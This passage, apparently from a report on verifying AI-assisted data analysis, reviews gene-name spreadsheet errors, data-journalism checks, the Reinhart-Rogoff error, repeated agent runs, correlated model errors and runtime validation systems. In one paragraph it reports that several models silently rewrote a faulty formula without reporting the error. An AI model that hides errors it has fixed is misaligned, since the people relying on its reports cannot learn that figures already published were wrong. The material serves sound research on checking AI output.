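Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, used software to search the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals between 2005 and 2015, and opened the suspect files to confirm the errors. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) had at least one gene name that had been converted to something else, such as a date. Sorting the column would have exposed the errors by moving the dates to the top. In several files the dates were already in the first few lines, so probably no one had reviewed those files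 properly.

The finding attracted a lot of attention, but the problem continued. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, searched a larger set of papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of 11,117, or 30.9%. The yearly figure stayed between 28% and 33%, with no sign of a decline after 2016.

The second search covered many more journals and also detected dates that Excel had turned into five-digit numbers, so the increase from 19.6% to 30.9% doesn't mean that researchers became more careless. Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so the gene name SEPT2 can become 2 September 2016 and then 42615. A reader who sees 42615 in a column of genes is unlikely to guess the original name.

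The committee that names human genes has since changed the names that spreadsheets were most likely to convert to dates. SEPT1, for example, is now SEPTIN1. Nobody has to notice the error if it no longer occurs, at least in new human data. Errors continued to appear, however, and in 2022 *Gene Updater* put the number of affected articles at roughly 50 to 100 a month.

Other researchers reuse these gene lists, and an inner join on gene name would drop any gene whose name was converted. Some scientists have argued that the problem hardly matters, and a few converted names in a long list may not affect the original paper's conclusions.

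### Checking analyses written by AI

People often check an AI system's analysis the way Panko's spreadsheet users checked spreadsheets. *Vibe Analysis* (2026) reports how 18 people who make data visualisations check the output of language models. Eight looked for visible errors, which one called the "sniff test". Five checked a few data points, five looked at summary statistics, three went back to the raw data and two read through the code. Some used several methods. The study recorded what people said they did and did not measure how many errors they caught.

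One participant compared the minimum, maximum and middle values with those of the source data. This check would have revealed the error in the cooling-centre example, because the missing district, Harbour, had the most hot days. The maximum would have fallen from 21 in the weather table to 17 in the joined table. If the join had dropped a typical district from a table of several hundred, the three values would have barely changed.

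People's training also affects what they check. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) describes a study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 analysts could consult an AI system's code, its written explanation, charts and intermediate tables. Those comfortable with code read it. Others relied on the explanation, or returned to the original data when they couldn't tell where an intermediate result had come from. According to *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), analysts with more professional experience seemed to check more deliberately. They decided what a table should look like and then checked whether it did.

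Many officials would have only the written explanation. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested ten marketing and sales professionals in that position, who used data at work but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read eight AI-written analyses of a television company's sales and listed the shortcomings.

Virk and Liu did a lot to make the participants careful. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Virk and Liu also corrected the explanations to match the code, a check that ordinary users don't get.

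Even so, no flaw was reliably caught, and all ten participants missed some that could have led to a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Half the participants noticed this. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although spotting it requires knowledge of marketing rather than statistics. They were better at spotting a faulty step than a missing one, which fits the spreadsheet research on omissions.

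In a second survey, 18 new participants read explanations that set out each step under its own heading. For half of each person's tasks, the explanations also listed two alternative methods for every step. Eight of nine people noticed that the AI had tested a single price when they saw the headings alone, compared with four of nine when they also saw the alternatives. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws, usually ones unrelated to the alternatives. With nine people in each group, these differences only hint that clear steps help and that extra technical detail can distract.

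Explanations can also increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Virk and Liu cite an earlier experiment in which explanations, including incorrect ones, made people rely more on an AI system's recommendations. A fluent methods paragraph could therefore make a wrong ranking more convincing without making it easier to check.

The bias may be strongest when the AI's output matches what the reader already believes. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* mentions a study in which people gave more weight to wrong AI estimates that matched their own initial mistakes. An officer who already expects Millfield to need a cooling centre might check the memo less closely than a colleague who expects Harbour to need one.

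Automation bias can't explain everything that Virk and Liu's participants missed, because they had a warning, a reason to be suspicious and a chance of a bonus. Training officials to distrust AI might correct excessive trust, but it won't teach them to recognise an unsuitable method or notice a missing district. The surveys were also small, and none of the studies asked officials to find a planted join error in merged public data.

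### How agents change the reviewer's job

Agents make fewer typing slips than people, and a script doesn't turn SEPT2 into a date unless someone programs it to. But avoiding these mistakes may remove only a small part of the risk. Suppose 23% of errors are mechanical, as in Panko's experiment, and an agent makes none of them. An error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.77%, and the chance of at least one error in 100 steps falls from 63% to 54%. The remaining errors are logic errors and omissions, which reviewers are worse at finding. The audit by Yan and colleagues found the same kinds of errors in an agent's work, and the most common silent errors came from selecting the wrong data.

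Good agents probably also make fewer logic errors than the people in Panko's studies. None of the tests described so far measured an agent's error rate per step, so nobody can put the right number into the formula.

Code can be easier to check than a spreadsheet because one line can perform the join for every district, so a reviewer who understands that line has checked them all. In a spreadsheet, each row can contain a different formula. But errors in code are still hard to find. According to Panko's 2016 review, a single inspector finds 20 to 40% of the errors in program code, while Aurigemma and Panko give 40 to 60%. If a reviewer found 30% of the errors, the chance that one remains in the example with 100 steps would be about 50% instead of 33%. The underlying experiments are mostly from the 1970s to the 1990s and did not involve data analysis, so they are only a rough guide.

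Agents can write code much faster than people can inspect it. Panko's 2016 review recommends that inspectors read no more than about 100 lines an hour, stop after about an hour because their attention fades, and work in teams of at least three. An agent can write a 600-line script in minutes. Inspecting it at the recommended pace would take three people six hours each, or 18 hours in total. A city that requested five such analyses a week would need 90 hours of inspection, more than two full-time jobs. Few councils will pay for this, whatever the law requires of the person who signs the analysis.

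AI systems can read faster than people, but in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of several models identified only 56.7% of planted errors, about the same share that one person finds in a spreadsheet.

Reviewers also can't find a fact that is missing from both the data and the code, however carefully they read. The staff who suspended Child Benefit payments couldn't have found the family's flight home from Vienna in the travel records, because the records didn't include it. Staff in the earlier pilot could rule out some matches only because they also checked a second source, the payroll tax records.

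## Checking by repeating the analysis

Repeating an analysis from the original files can reveal a mistake that a reviewer might not recognise when reading it, because a different answer shows that something needs explaining. Data journalists, who build news stories from public datasets, routinely repeat analyses this way and have written down how they do it.

### How data journalists check a finding

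Jennifer Forsyth of the Wall Street Journal asks her reporters whether they have all the records or a subset, and how many people each percentage is based on. If they matched datasets by name, she asks how they know the records belong to the same people. She asks these questions to avoid a "nightmare" she described, in which she had to testify in a lawsuit about a story she hadn't properly verified (Sanderson, 2017, *How to bulletproof your data story*).

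Joel Engelhardt of the Palm Beach Post told the same panel how his team checked a spreadsheet of overdose deaths. A clerical worker at the local medical examiner's office had compiled the spreadsheet, which had about 100 columns of untidy data. The reporters obtained the cover pages of the examiner's original reports, along with police and state records. They then called the families of the 216 people who had died from heroin overdoses. This way they could find errors that the spreadsheet alone would not reveal, such as a mistyped cause of death.

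In *Bulletproofing the data project*, Cohen explains how, at the New York Times, she traced data back to its origins by looking at the forms behind a dataset and talking to the people who filled them in. An old version of the federal contracts database shows why this helps. Code "A" marked a payment to a contractor and code "B" marked money returned to the government, but the returned amounts had no minus sign. If a contractor received $10 million and returned $4 million, a simple total would show $14 million instead of $6 million.

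Journalists also compare their totals with published ones. Cohen combined 11 spreadsheets into a database of 3 million immigration records and got a total within about 100 of an official figure of roughly 300,000. The guide to bad data from Quartz, a business news site, gives the example of a list with 2,467 uses of force by police, when the police chief has recently told an interviewer there were fewer than 2,000. The two figures may cover different periods, or one may be wrong.

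ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, published Jennifer LaFleur's guide to "bulletproofing" data, written with advice from journalists at three newspapers, according to Source's *ProPublica's News Apps Guides*. In *Go for accurate, not "good enough"*, LaFleur's checks for every dataset include knowing how many records there should be and whether every state or county is present. Either check would have caught the missing district in the Millfield ranking.

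A colleague then repeats the work. *Data journalism*, a guide for editors, recommends writing new scripts instead of rerunning the old ones. Rerunning the cooling-centre script would put Millfield first every time, but a colleague who wrote a new one might use a left join and see a blank beside Harbour. McGrath's *How to build a bulletproof data story* also recommends that reporters import the data again, because importing can introduce mistakes.

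Source's *Peer Reviewing Our Data Stories* describes a stricter version, in which two people separately decide how to analyse the data before anyone has a result, then meet to compare their methods. If two officers did this for the cooling-centre request and defined "need" differently, the council would learn that the ranking depends on the definition chosen.

Repeating an analysis requires good notes. ProPublica's *Data best practices* (2023) tells reporters to save an unaltered copy of the original file and log every sort, formula and row count, so that someone else can get the same answer. Cohen also logs her reasons for each decision, and chooses the less newsworthy answer when a decision is close. Before publication, she goes back to the data and redoes the analysis behind every fact in the story.

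Finally, journalists show their findings to the agency or company concerned. For its Surgeon Scorecard, which rated surgeons by their complication rates, ProPublica first sent a detailed description of the method to scholars and patient safety experts. A council could do the same by sending its ranking to every district office before the vote, so that an office such as Harbour's could quickly point out a mistake.

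An agency's answer can be wrong too. When Cohen asked about a sharp fall in police disciplinary cases in 2012, the agency's data expert told her that the records were complete. She later requested the file on a case that had been in the news and learned that recent cases were missing because cases stay secret until a hearing, often six to eight months after the complaint.

These guides are advice from experienced people, and none measures how many errors a given check catches. The checks also take time. Cohen spent about three weeks finding out what the immigration agency meant by a person's "most serious" conviction, and Quartz warns that a reporter who tested every dataset for every problem in its guide would never publish anything.

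### A crime wave outside the newspaper's door

In 2009 the Los Angeles Police Department's public map showed a block of West 1st Street, directly in front of the Los Angeles Times, as the place in the city where a person was most likely to be a victim of crime. The newspaper's *Highest crime rate in L.A.?* describes how its reporters found out why when they prepared the same data for their own crime website.

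The crimes were real but had happened elsewhere. The map relied on geocoding software, which converts written addresses into points on a map. When the software couldn't interpret an address, such as the junction of Paloma Street and Adams Boulevard, it used a default point for Los Angeles near City Hall. Between October 2008 and March 2009 it put 1,380 crimes there, nearly eight a day and 4% of all crimes on the map. Each was also missing from the neighbourhood where it had happened, so the map could miss a real rise in crime as well as show a false one.

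The site had been running for three years, and the police did not know about the problem until the reporters told them. One reason may be that it showed only seven days at a time. A visitor might see 39 serious crimes on the block, which is alarming but possible in a city centre. The full total of 1,380 at a single point is obviously strange. A resident had complained that a crime against him wasn't on the map, but the sergeant in charge assumed the entry had expired.

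EveryBlock, a website that republished local data, repeatedly ranked the surrounding ZIP code as the city's most dangerous. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, said the data had passed a "human sniff test".

As a first fix, the contractor gave the crimes it could not map the coordinates latitude zero and longitude zero, a point off the coast of West Africa. The locations were still wrong, but the error was much easier to notice. Quartz's guide lists that point, nicknamed Null Island, among the values that should make a reporter suspicious.

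EveryBlock's repair was better. It began to geocode each address itself and compare the result with the police department's. Gahran (2009) reports that if the two points were more than 375 metres apart, EveryBlock left the crime off the map and explained why. It also added an "Unknown" row to its tables, with the number and percentage of records it couldn't place. The comparison in effect repeated the police department's analysis for every record, and would miss an error only when both programs put the crime in the same wrong place.

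But comparing locations can't find a crime that isn't in the data. That July, Berg (2009), in *Thousands of Crimes Not Displaying on LAPD Crime Map*, reported that the police map had left out about 19,000 incidents, or 40% of the crimes reported since January. The missing incidents included 26 homicides. To find that error, someone had to compare the number of crimes on the map with the number in the department's own records.

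### What a student found in the original spreadsheet

In January 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff presented a short paper on public debt. They reported that in 20 advanced economies since the Second World War, growth averaged 3 to 4% a year when debt was low or moderate, and −0.1% when debt was above 90% of GDP. Politicians who wanted spending cuts cited the finding widely, and a 2013 budget plan by the US congressman Paul Ryan cited no other evidence on how high debt affects growth.

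Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, chose the paper for a class assignment to reproduce a published result, but he couldn't reproduce it. He and his professors assumed the mistake was his, according to the BBC's *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon*. One professor told him that it wasn't too hard and he should sort it out.

Herndon was working from data that Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online. The files were well documented but did not show which series, years and methods the paper had used. His early results were close to those he eventually published as correct, but he had no way of knowing this. A junior officer would probably doubt herself too if she ranked Harbour first after a consultant's memo had ranked Millfield first.

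After some correspondence, Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet. It contained a formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. With the file, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, could also take the published number apart. These are the countries and years that had gone into it:

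| Country | Years with debt above 90% of GDP | Average growth in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% |
| New Zealand | 1 | −7.6% |

Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight, so one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. The simple average of the seven growth rates is almost exactly zero, but it became −0.1% because someone had copied New Zealand's figure into the summary sheet as −7.9 instead of −7.6. If every year counts equally, the same table gives an average of 1.7%.

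The paper had also left out some early years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The omitted years included four in which New Zealand had high debt, and its economy grew by between 7.7 and 11.9% in three of them. Herndon and his professors restored the missing countries and years, weighted every year equally, and found average growth of 2.2% in high-debt years.

The spreadsheet error accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two results, and the copying mistake for another 0.1. The remaining 1.9 came from Reinhart and Rogoff's choices about which years to exclude and how to weight the data.

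Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, admits the error but defends those choices. He argues that equal weighting is normal in international finance because it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating. He says he and Reinhart left out years whose data they still doubted. He also points out that the 2010 paper gave other estimates, including a median, that were close to Herndon's, and that a longer paper in 2012 put average growth at 2.3%.

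Weighting every country equally counts New Zealand's single year as much as Britain's 19, which surely isn't right. But weighting every year equally treats Britain's 19 consecutive years as separate pieces of evidence, even though they aren't independent.

Repeating the analysis from public data was enough to show that the published number was doubtful. The original file was needed to separate an error that everyone acknowledges from choices that economists can still argue about. A council could follow the same order by having a second analyst start with the data and the question, without seeing the first agent's work, and open that agent's code only if the answers differ. This last step is possible only if the first agent has kept its execution trace.

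### The same request, 480 times

An AI agent can redo in minutes an analysis that would take a person several days, so a council could run the same request ten times and compare the answers.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, did this with 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, such as members of health boards and deputy ministers. The Investigative Journalism Foundation had compiled the records, which had the usual inconsistent names and missing values. Each model had to write code for five steps:

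1. Combine 12 yearly files, from 2013 to 2024.
2. Mark a record as a reappointment if the same name, position and organisation had appeared before.
3. Calculate the share of reappointments for each organisation in each year.
4. Fit a straight line to test whether that share rises or falls with the number of appointments.
5. Draw a chart.

The researchers tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. In some runs they gave the model all five steps in one request, and in others they gave it one step at a time. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each combination ten times, for 480 runs in total, and compared the results with a human analyst's.

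Runs with identical settings often produced different results, even at a temperature of zero, where a model should nearly always choose the most likely word. The code almost always produced tables with the right columns and plausible values, so the tables would have passed a format check.

Most of the divergence from the human analysis came in steps 2 and 3, which prepared the data. Some models left out files or read the years differently. They also sorted tied records in different orders, so different records counted as the first appointment. Other differences came from the records with no organisation, about 56 in all (1.5%). By default, the Python library pandas drops such rows when it calculates group totals.

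The instruction for step 2 could be read in two ways. The original files already marked 874 records as reappointments. Suppose someone first joined a board in 2011 and was reappointed in 2013. The files contain only the 2013 record, marked as a reappointment. Code that keeps the existing marks will count it as a reappointment, but code that ignores them and works out reappointments from the rest of the data will treat it as a first appointment. This could be one reason why, when a model's rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower.

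The differences carried through to step 4. The slope of the line varied in size and even in direction, so organisations with more appointments could appear to reappoint more people in one run and fewer in another. The results fell into clusters, which suggests that the models were using a few distinct approaches rather than making random errors.

Most runs still supported the human analyst's conclusion that there was no clear relationship. Researchers usually call a relationship statistically significant if the slope is at least about twice its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. None of the runs given the steps one at a time passed that threshold, but a few of those given everything in one request did. An official who ran the analysis only once could, by bad luck, have got one of these significant results.

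Splitting the task into steps did not make it more reliable overall, because a failure at any step stopped the rest. Gemini Flash 3 finished every run when it received the whole task at once, but when it received one step at a time, it looked for a file in the wrong place and failed every run, though at least visibly.

The study covers one task and one dataset. The models wrote their code without seeing any results, whereas an agent in practice can inspect a table and correct itself. Cui and Alexander acknowledge that the human analysis is not necessarily the right one. Human analysts diverge in the same way. In an earlier project that the paper cites, 29 research teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

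Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times, with models from at least two companies, and looking at the spread of results. For a council, the spread may be more useful than any single answer. If Harbour comes first in all ten runs, the ranking doesn't depend on small choices in the code. If it comes first in only six, somebody should find out how the other four runs differed.

### What agreement proves

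When two analyses disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the question has more than one reading. Agreement is harder to interpret, because how much it proves depends on whether the analyses tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Suppose that each of two analyses has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. Now suppose that a misreading they share causes six of those ten percentage points, for example because both treat the same ambiguous column as the number of residents. Both are then wrong in at least 6% of cases. If the rest of their errors are independent, the full picture is:

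| Outcome | All errors independent | Six of the ten points shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 86.2% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 7.7% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 6.2% |

The shared misreading makes it six times as likely that both analyses are wrong. It also makes disagreements between them, which would warn the council of an error, less than half as common.

A shared misreading also tends to produce the same wrong number, while unrelated mistakes usually produce different ones. If unrelated mistakes never match, the two analyses in the right-hand column agree 92.2% of the time, and agreement reduces the risk of a wrong answer only from 10% to 6.5%. More runs would not reduce the risk from shared misreadings, because every run would make the same mistake.

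Engineers once hoped to make critical software safe by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification.

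Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable, and six never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more versions should have failed together in roughly 126 cases, but they did so in 1,255. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some inputs were hard for programmers in general, much as all three members of Panko's inspection groups missed certain spreadsheet errors.

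Language models have more in common than those students did, since their makers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, which supports the advice to use models from two companies. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

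That study used multiple-choice questions and a test of screening job applicants, so the 60% isn't a rate for data analysis. The eye study by Wu and colleagues is a closer example. Seven of the nine runs in which the agent planned its own analysis left out the same 184 eyes, so a majority vote would have confirmed the error.

Agreement between agents is even weaker evidence when the error is in the source. Agents from any number of companies would have agreed that the immigration contract was worth $8 billion, because that was the figure mistyped in the source.

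A second analysis is therefore more useful if it uses a different source, as the Palm Beach reporters did when they called families, or a different program, as EveryBlock did. The second agent should also receive the council's original question. If it is asked only to multiply hot days by older residents, it will repeat the first agent's definition of need and confirm the result.

### Asking another model to look for errors

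Having a second model read the first one's work takes less work than repeating the analysis. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (Thorne, 2025) tested how well models do this as part of FLARE, a benchmark of spreadsheet tasks.

In one test, 20 models inspected a simple profit-and-loss spreadsheet for a computer chip factory, which contained 12 planted errors. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all 12, and the weakest, ChatGPT-4o mini, found two. On average, the models found about eight, or 67%, a little above the 60% that people working alone find in other spreadsheets.

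The stronger models were good at finding logic errors, such as formulas that referred to the wrong cells. Many models missed slips such as a misspelled month or a unit price of 50 that should have been 500. Panko found nearly the reverse among human inspectors. Anderson's experiment showed that people aren't always good at finding slips either. But if the difference between people and models holds up, a person and a model would make a better pair of reviewers than two people or two models.

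A second, much harder test used formulas that classify triangles by side length, with four planted logic errors. One formula, for example, returned the wrong side as the shortest. Models could earn one point for finding each error and another for fixing it. The best score was three out of eight, and no model found or fixed either of the two formulas that returned the wrong side. Both models that had found 11 of the 12 errors in the factory spreadsheet scored zero.

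Several models rewrote the formula, which fixed one of the errors, but they didn't report the error. The new formula would work, but a council that had already published figures from the old one wouldn't learn that those figures were wrong.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would certainly score higher. Each model had only one attempt, and the scoring did not deduct points for false alarms. A reviewer that lists 40 possible problems may include all 12 real ones, but someone then has to investigate the other 28.

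The more recent *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that combined AI reviews did only about as well as one person checking a spreadsheet. However, its tasks differ too much from Thorne's for a comparison to show whether AI reviewers are improving.

DS-STAR, the agent that Yan and colleagues audited, delivered hundreds of silent errors even though a language model reviews its results. The reviewing model gets the same files and question as the agent that wrote the code. If it misinterprets an ambiguous column in the same way, it will miss the error.

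## Automatic checks on data, code and results

A validation check is a rule that software runs to accept, flag or reject a step in an analysis. A check that only counts rows can't misread a column the way a reviewing model can, because it doesn't interpret the column. Validation checks give the same result every time on the same data and take very little computation, but they detect only the faults that someone has written a rule for.

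### Six checks, in the order an analysis runs

The last check in this table uses a control total, a figure already known from a trusted source, such as a city's published population.

| Check | What it reads | When it fires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique keys | The key in each table, before the join | A key repeats in a table that should have one row per district | Missing districts; unique but wrong codes |
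| Unmatched rows | The keys in both tables | A key appears in only one of them | Repeated keys; false matches |
| Row count | The number of rows before and after the join | The number changes when it shouldn't | Lost and repeated rows that cancel out |
| Declared units | The unit label on each column | The code compares or adds different units without converting them | Wrong or missing labels; one unit with two meanings |
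| Plausible range | Each value, with a minimum and maximum | A value falls outside the range | Wrong values inside the range |
| Control total | The computed total and the known one | They differ by more than a set tolerance | Errors that cancel out in the total |

The earlier example of grants to three districts shows why a matching total is not enough. The row count and the population total pass. The grant total of £250,000 also passes, because the missing district, A, received no grants. But the key check fails because C appears twice in the list of grants, and the check for unmatched rows fails because A appears only in the population table.

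Counting the unmatched rows in each table can also help explain a fault. In the cooling-centre example, code 02 is left over in the weather table and code 05 in the population table, which suggests that a code has changed. Leftover rows in only one table would suggest missing data.

The key check has to count repeats in the data, because a database's labels can mislead. In a table with one row per district per year, the database may mark the district column as part of the key even though each district appears several times. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a system that measures uniqueness for this reason. The system also accepts a join only if the values in the two columns overlap.

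None of these counts shows whether the matched rows belong together. *Uber-Join* (2026) uses a language model to judge a sample of joined pairs, since a model may recognize "CHOP" as the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. On the paper's benchmarks, at least 96% of the pairs the model accepted were correct. This check helps find false matches but not missed ones, which never appear among the joined pairs.

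Some software removes repeated rows automatically. The tool in *ModularSQL* (2026) deletes identical rows when a result has at least five times as many rows as distinct rows. The threshold is high because some duplicates are real, such as two people with the same name. The tool would not help with the three districts, because District C's two rows show different grants. If both grants had been £75,000, the rows would have been identical, and deleting one would have removed a real payment.

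How well range checks and control totals work depends on the limits someone chooses. In the earlier water example, the code read 12 µg/L as 0.012. A range of 0 to 50 accepts both numbers, but if the laboratory can't detect less than 0.1 µg/L, a minimum of 0.1 would flag 0.012. Control totals need some tolerance because two sources rarely agree exactly, but in a city of a million people, a tolerance of 1% would miss the omission of a district of 9,000.

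### How RADAR checks an agent while it works

An agent can skip a check if it decides for itself when to run one. Yan and colleagues put their checks in a runtime, the software that carries out the agent's operations, so the agent can't avoid them. Their system, RADAR, works in five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, RADAR scans each file and writes a "Source Card". The card lists the columns, some typical values and the position of each table in the file. It also records coverage, meaning whether the scan read all the data or only part of it.
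2. When a question arrives, a language model lists the information needed to answer it and uses the cards to choose files. RADAR then retrieves relevant rows and passages and keeps a note of where each one came from.
3. The agent requests every operation as one of eight types. It can, for example, load a table, list the values in a column, run a database query or submit an answer. A query must name its input tables, so RADAR can look up what it has already recorded about them.
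4. RADAR checks the request, and either rejects it with an explanation or carries it out.
5. RADAR records the result, including the number of rows. If a join or filter returns no rows, it inspects the keys and values and reports what it finds. The agent then decides whether to revise the query, since an empty result can be correct.

Before running a query, RADAR goes through its rules one at a time. It skips rules that can't handle that form of query and rules that need observations RADAR doesn't have. If the query breaks a rule that applies, RADAR blocks it and returns a description of the conflict, the evidence and a suggestion for revising the query to the agent. If no rule rejects the query, it runs.

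Coverage of a column's values matters most when checking filters. Suppose an agent keeps only the rows for "United States", but the column uses "USA". A preview that shows only "USA" and "Canada" doesn't prove that "United States" is absent, because it may appear further down. RADAR rejects the filter only if RADAR has the full list of the column's values. If the column has *d* distinct values, not counting blanks, the list must contain exactly *d* values, all different, and *d* must not exceed a fixed limit.

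This caution prevents many false alarms, but it also lets a query pass when no rule can check it. Another rule rejects column names that don't exist in any of the inputs. A third stops the agent from combining two tables without a condition for matching rows, unless it explicitly asks for every combination of rows. That rule prevented the 25-row table described earlier.

The rules would probably not stop the join that dropped Harbour, because it uses a valid key and returns some rows. RADAR would record that the join returned three rows, but the agent would have to notice that Harbour was missing. In a similar case, a join lost a year of data, and the agent inspected the result, saw the gap and repaired it.

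Yan and colleagues compared RADAR with DS-STAR on the 1,054 tasks in their audit, running both on the same model:

| Result | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Tasks with no answer delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors, as a share of delivered answers | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong transformation, same measure | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| Wrong scope or selection, same measure | 17.6% | 15.6% |

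RADAR made fewer silent errors even though it delivered more answers. It removed most of the transformation errors, which often leave evidence in the data, such as a table with too many rows. Scope errors barely fell, and they make up more than half of the silent errors that remain. If an agent filters for 2011 instead of 2021, and both years are in the column, the filter is valid and comparing it with the data cannot show that it is wrong.

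Yan and colleagues removed parts of RADAR one at a time to see which mattered. Without the checks, feedback and automatic repairs, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. Without the evidence from the files that RADAR gives the agent at the start, they rose to 409, about the same as DS-STAR. The initial evidence therefore prevented at least as many errors as the checks did. Removing the evidence lowered the score more in KramaBench, where the agent has to search many files (10.7 points, against 7.7 for the checks), but removing the checks lowered it more on the financial questions of DABStep (10.2 points against 8.2).

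Even with its checks, RADAR was cheaper and faster than DS-STAR. It answered KramaBench's 104 questions for $1.16 in total and averaged 89 seconds per question, while DS-STAR cost $3.47 and averaged 307 seconds per question. RADAR was less accurate than DS-STAR on DABStep's easy questions (80.6% against 86.1%), but it roughly doubled accuracy on the hard ones, from 22.8% to 47.1%.

### Checks based on approved definitions

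Catching scope errors requires information from outside the data, such as a written definition of each measure. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system that stores approved definitions. Each definition specifies the measure's formula, the permitted joins, the required filters and what counts as one unit. For example, a count of a garage's repair orders must count an order with five lines once. Software checks each query against these definitions and returns any violations to the agent, which gets up to three chances to revise.

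Pillai tested the system on real US vehicle-safety data, including 271,718 consumer complaints. Given only the structure of the tables, Claude Opus 4.8 returned the right values for 65% of the questions. It reached 68% with the definitions but no enforcement, and 97 to 100% across runs with GROUND. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test, because only GROUND received the rule about which complaints each user could see. Users who worked for a manufacturer could see only that company's complaints, while a regulator could see all of them.

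Four models were also tested on harder questions, and none of the queries that GROUND approved lacked a required filter. The method partly guarantees this result, because the same check was used for scoring. Having the required filters also didn't make the answers correct. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, gave correct values for only 25% of the harder questions with GROUND. In all three runs, Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for year-on-year change, which had no approved definition.

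Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, used two invented company databases to measure how often such checks reject correct queries and how often the answers that pass are wrong. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But of the answers that passed, 14 out of 86 were wrong in one set of questions and 8 out of 24 in another. Someone who sees "all checks passed" beside a figure could easily overestimate how likely the figure is to be correct.

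In the final test, Lee's agent returned 37 answers. It gave no wrong numbers for questions that had an answer, but 13 of its answers were to questions that it should have declined or asked the user to clarify. Definitions can also reduce this problem. If the word "revenue" matches two approved measures, the software stops and prompts the user to choose one, so it doesn't rely on the model to notice the ambiguity. An error in a definition can still escape every check, because all the checks use the same definitions.

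### What ontologies catch

An ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations permitted between them. For example, it might allow a birth date for a person but not for a city. Software can use it to restrict what an agent reads, or to check an answer afterwards.

In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026) use an automatic check to restrict which files an AI agent can use. One agent proposes what each file and column means and which columns refer to the same concept, and a second tests the proposals against the data. When a question arrives, the analysing agent must read a file's description before adding the file to its list for that task. The software rejects any attempt to use a file that isn't on the list.

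With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this agent scored 73.0% on KramaBench. An ordinary agent scored 56.4% without an ontology and 60.9% when it could consult the same ontology but was free to ignore it, so most of the improvement came with enforcement. Leaving out the agent that tests the proposals lowered the full system's score to 66.6%. With GPT-6 Luna, the full system scored only 53.0%. Even a tested ontology can still contain a wrong interpretation of a column if that interpretation fits all the column's values.

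An ontology can also reject good work. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, measured this with seven models that answered 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins. Each model tried every question three times. The researchers then applied ontologies from different sources to the answers:

| Source of the ontology | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged |
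|---|---|---|
| The database's own curators | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| A program that summarised the data | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, first draft | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, second draft | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, third draft | 43.4% | 24.3% |

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The curators' ontology would flag 19 of the wrong answers and about 151 of the correct ones, so 89% of its flags would be false alarms. If answers were flagged at random, 90% would be. According to the paper, Google requires that fewer than 10% of the warnings from its code-checking tools be false alarms, because programmers stop trusting tools that are often wrong.

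Most of the false alarms the researchers examined came from terms that the database used but the ontology didn't list. The ontology also didn't match its own data in places. For example, it declared one field to be a decimal number, although all 139 values were whole numbers.

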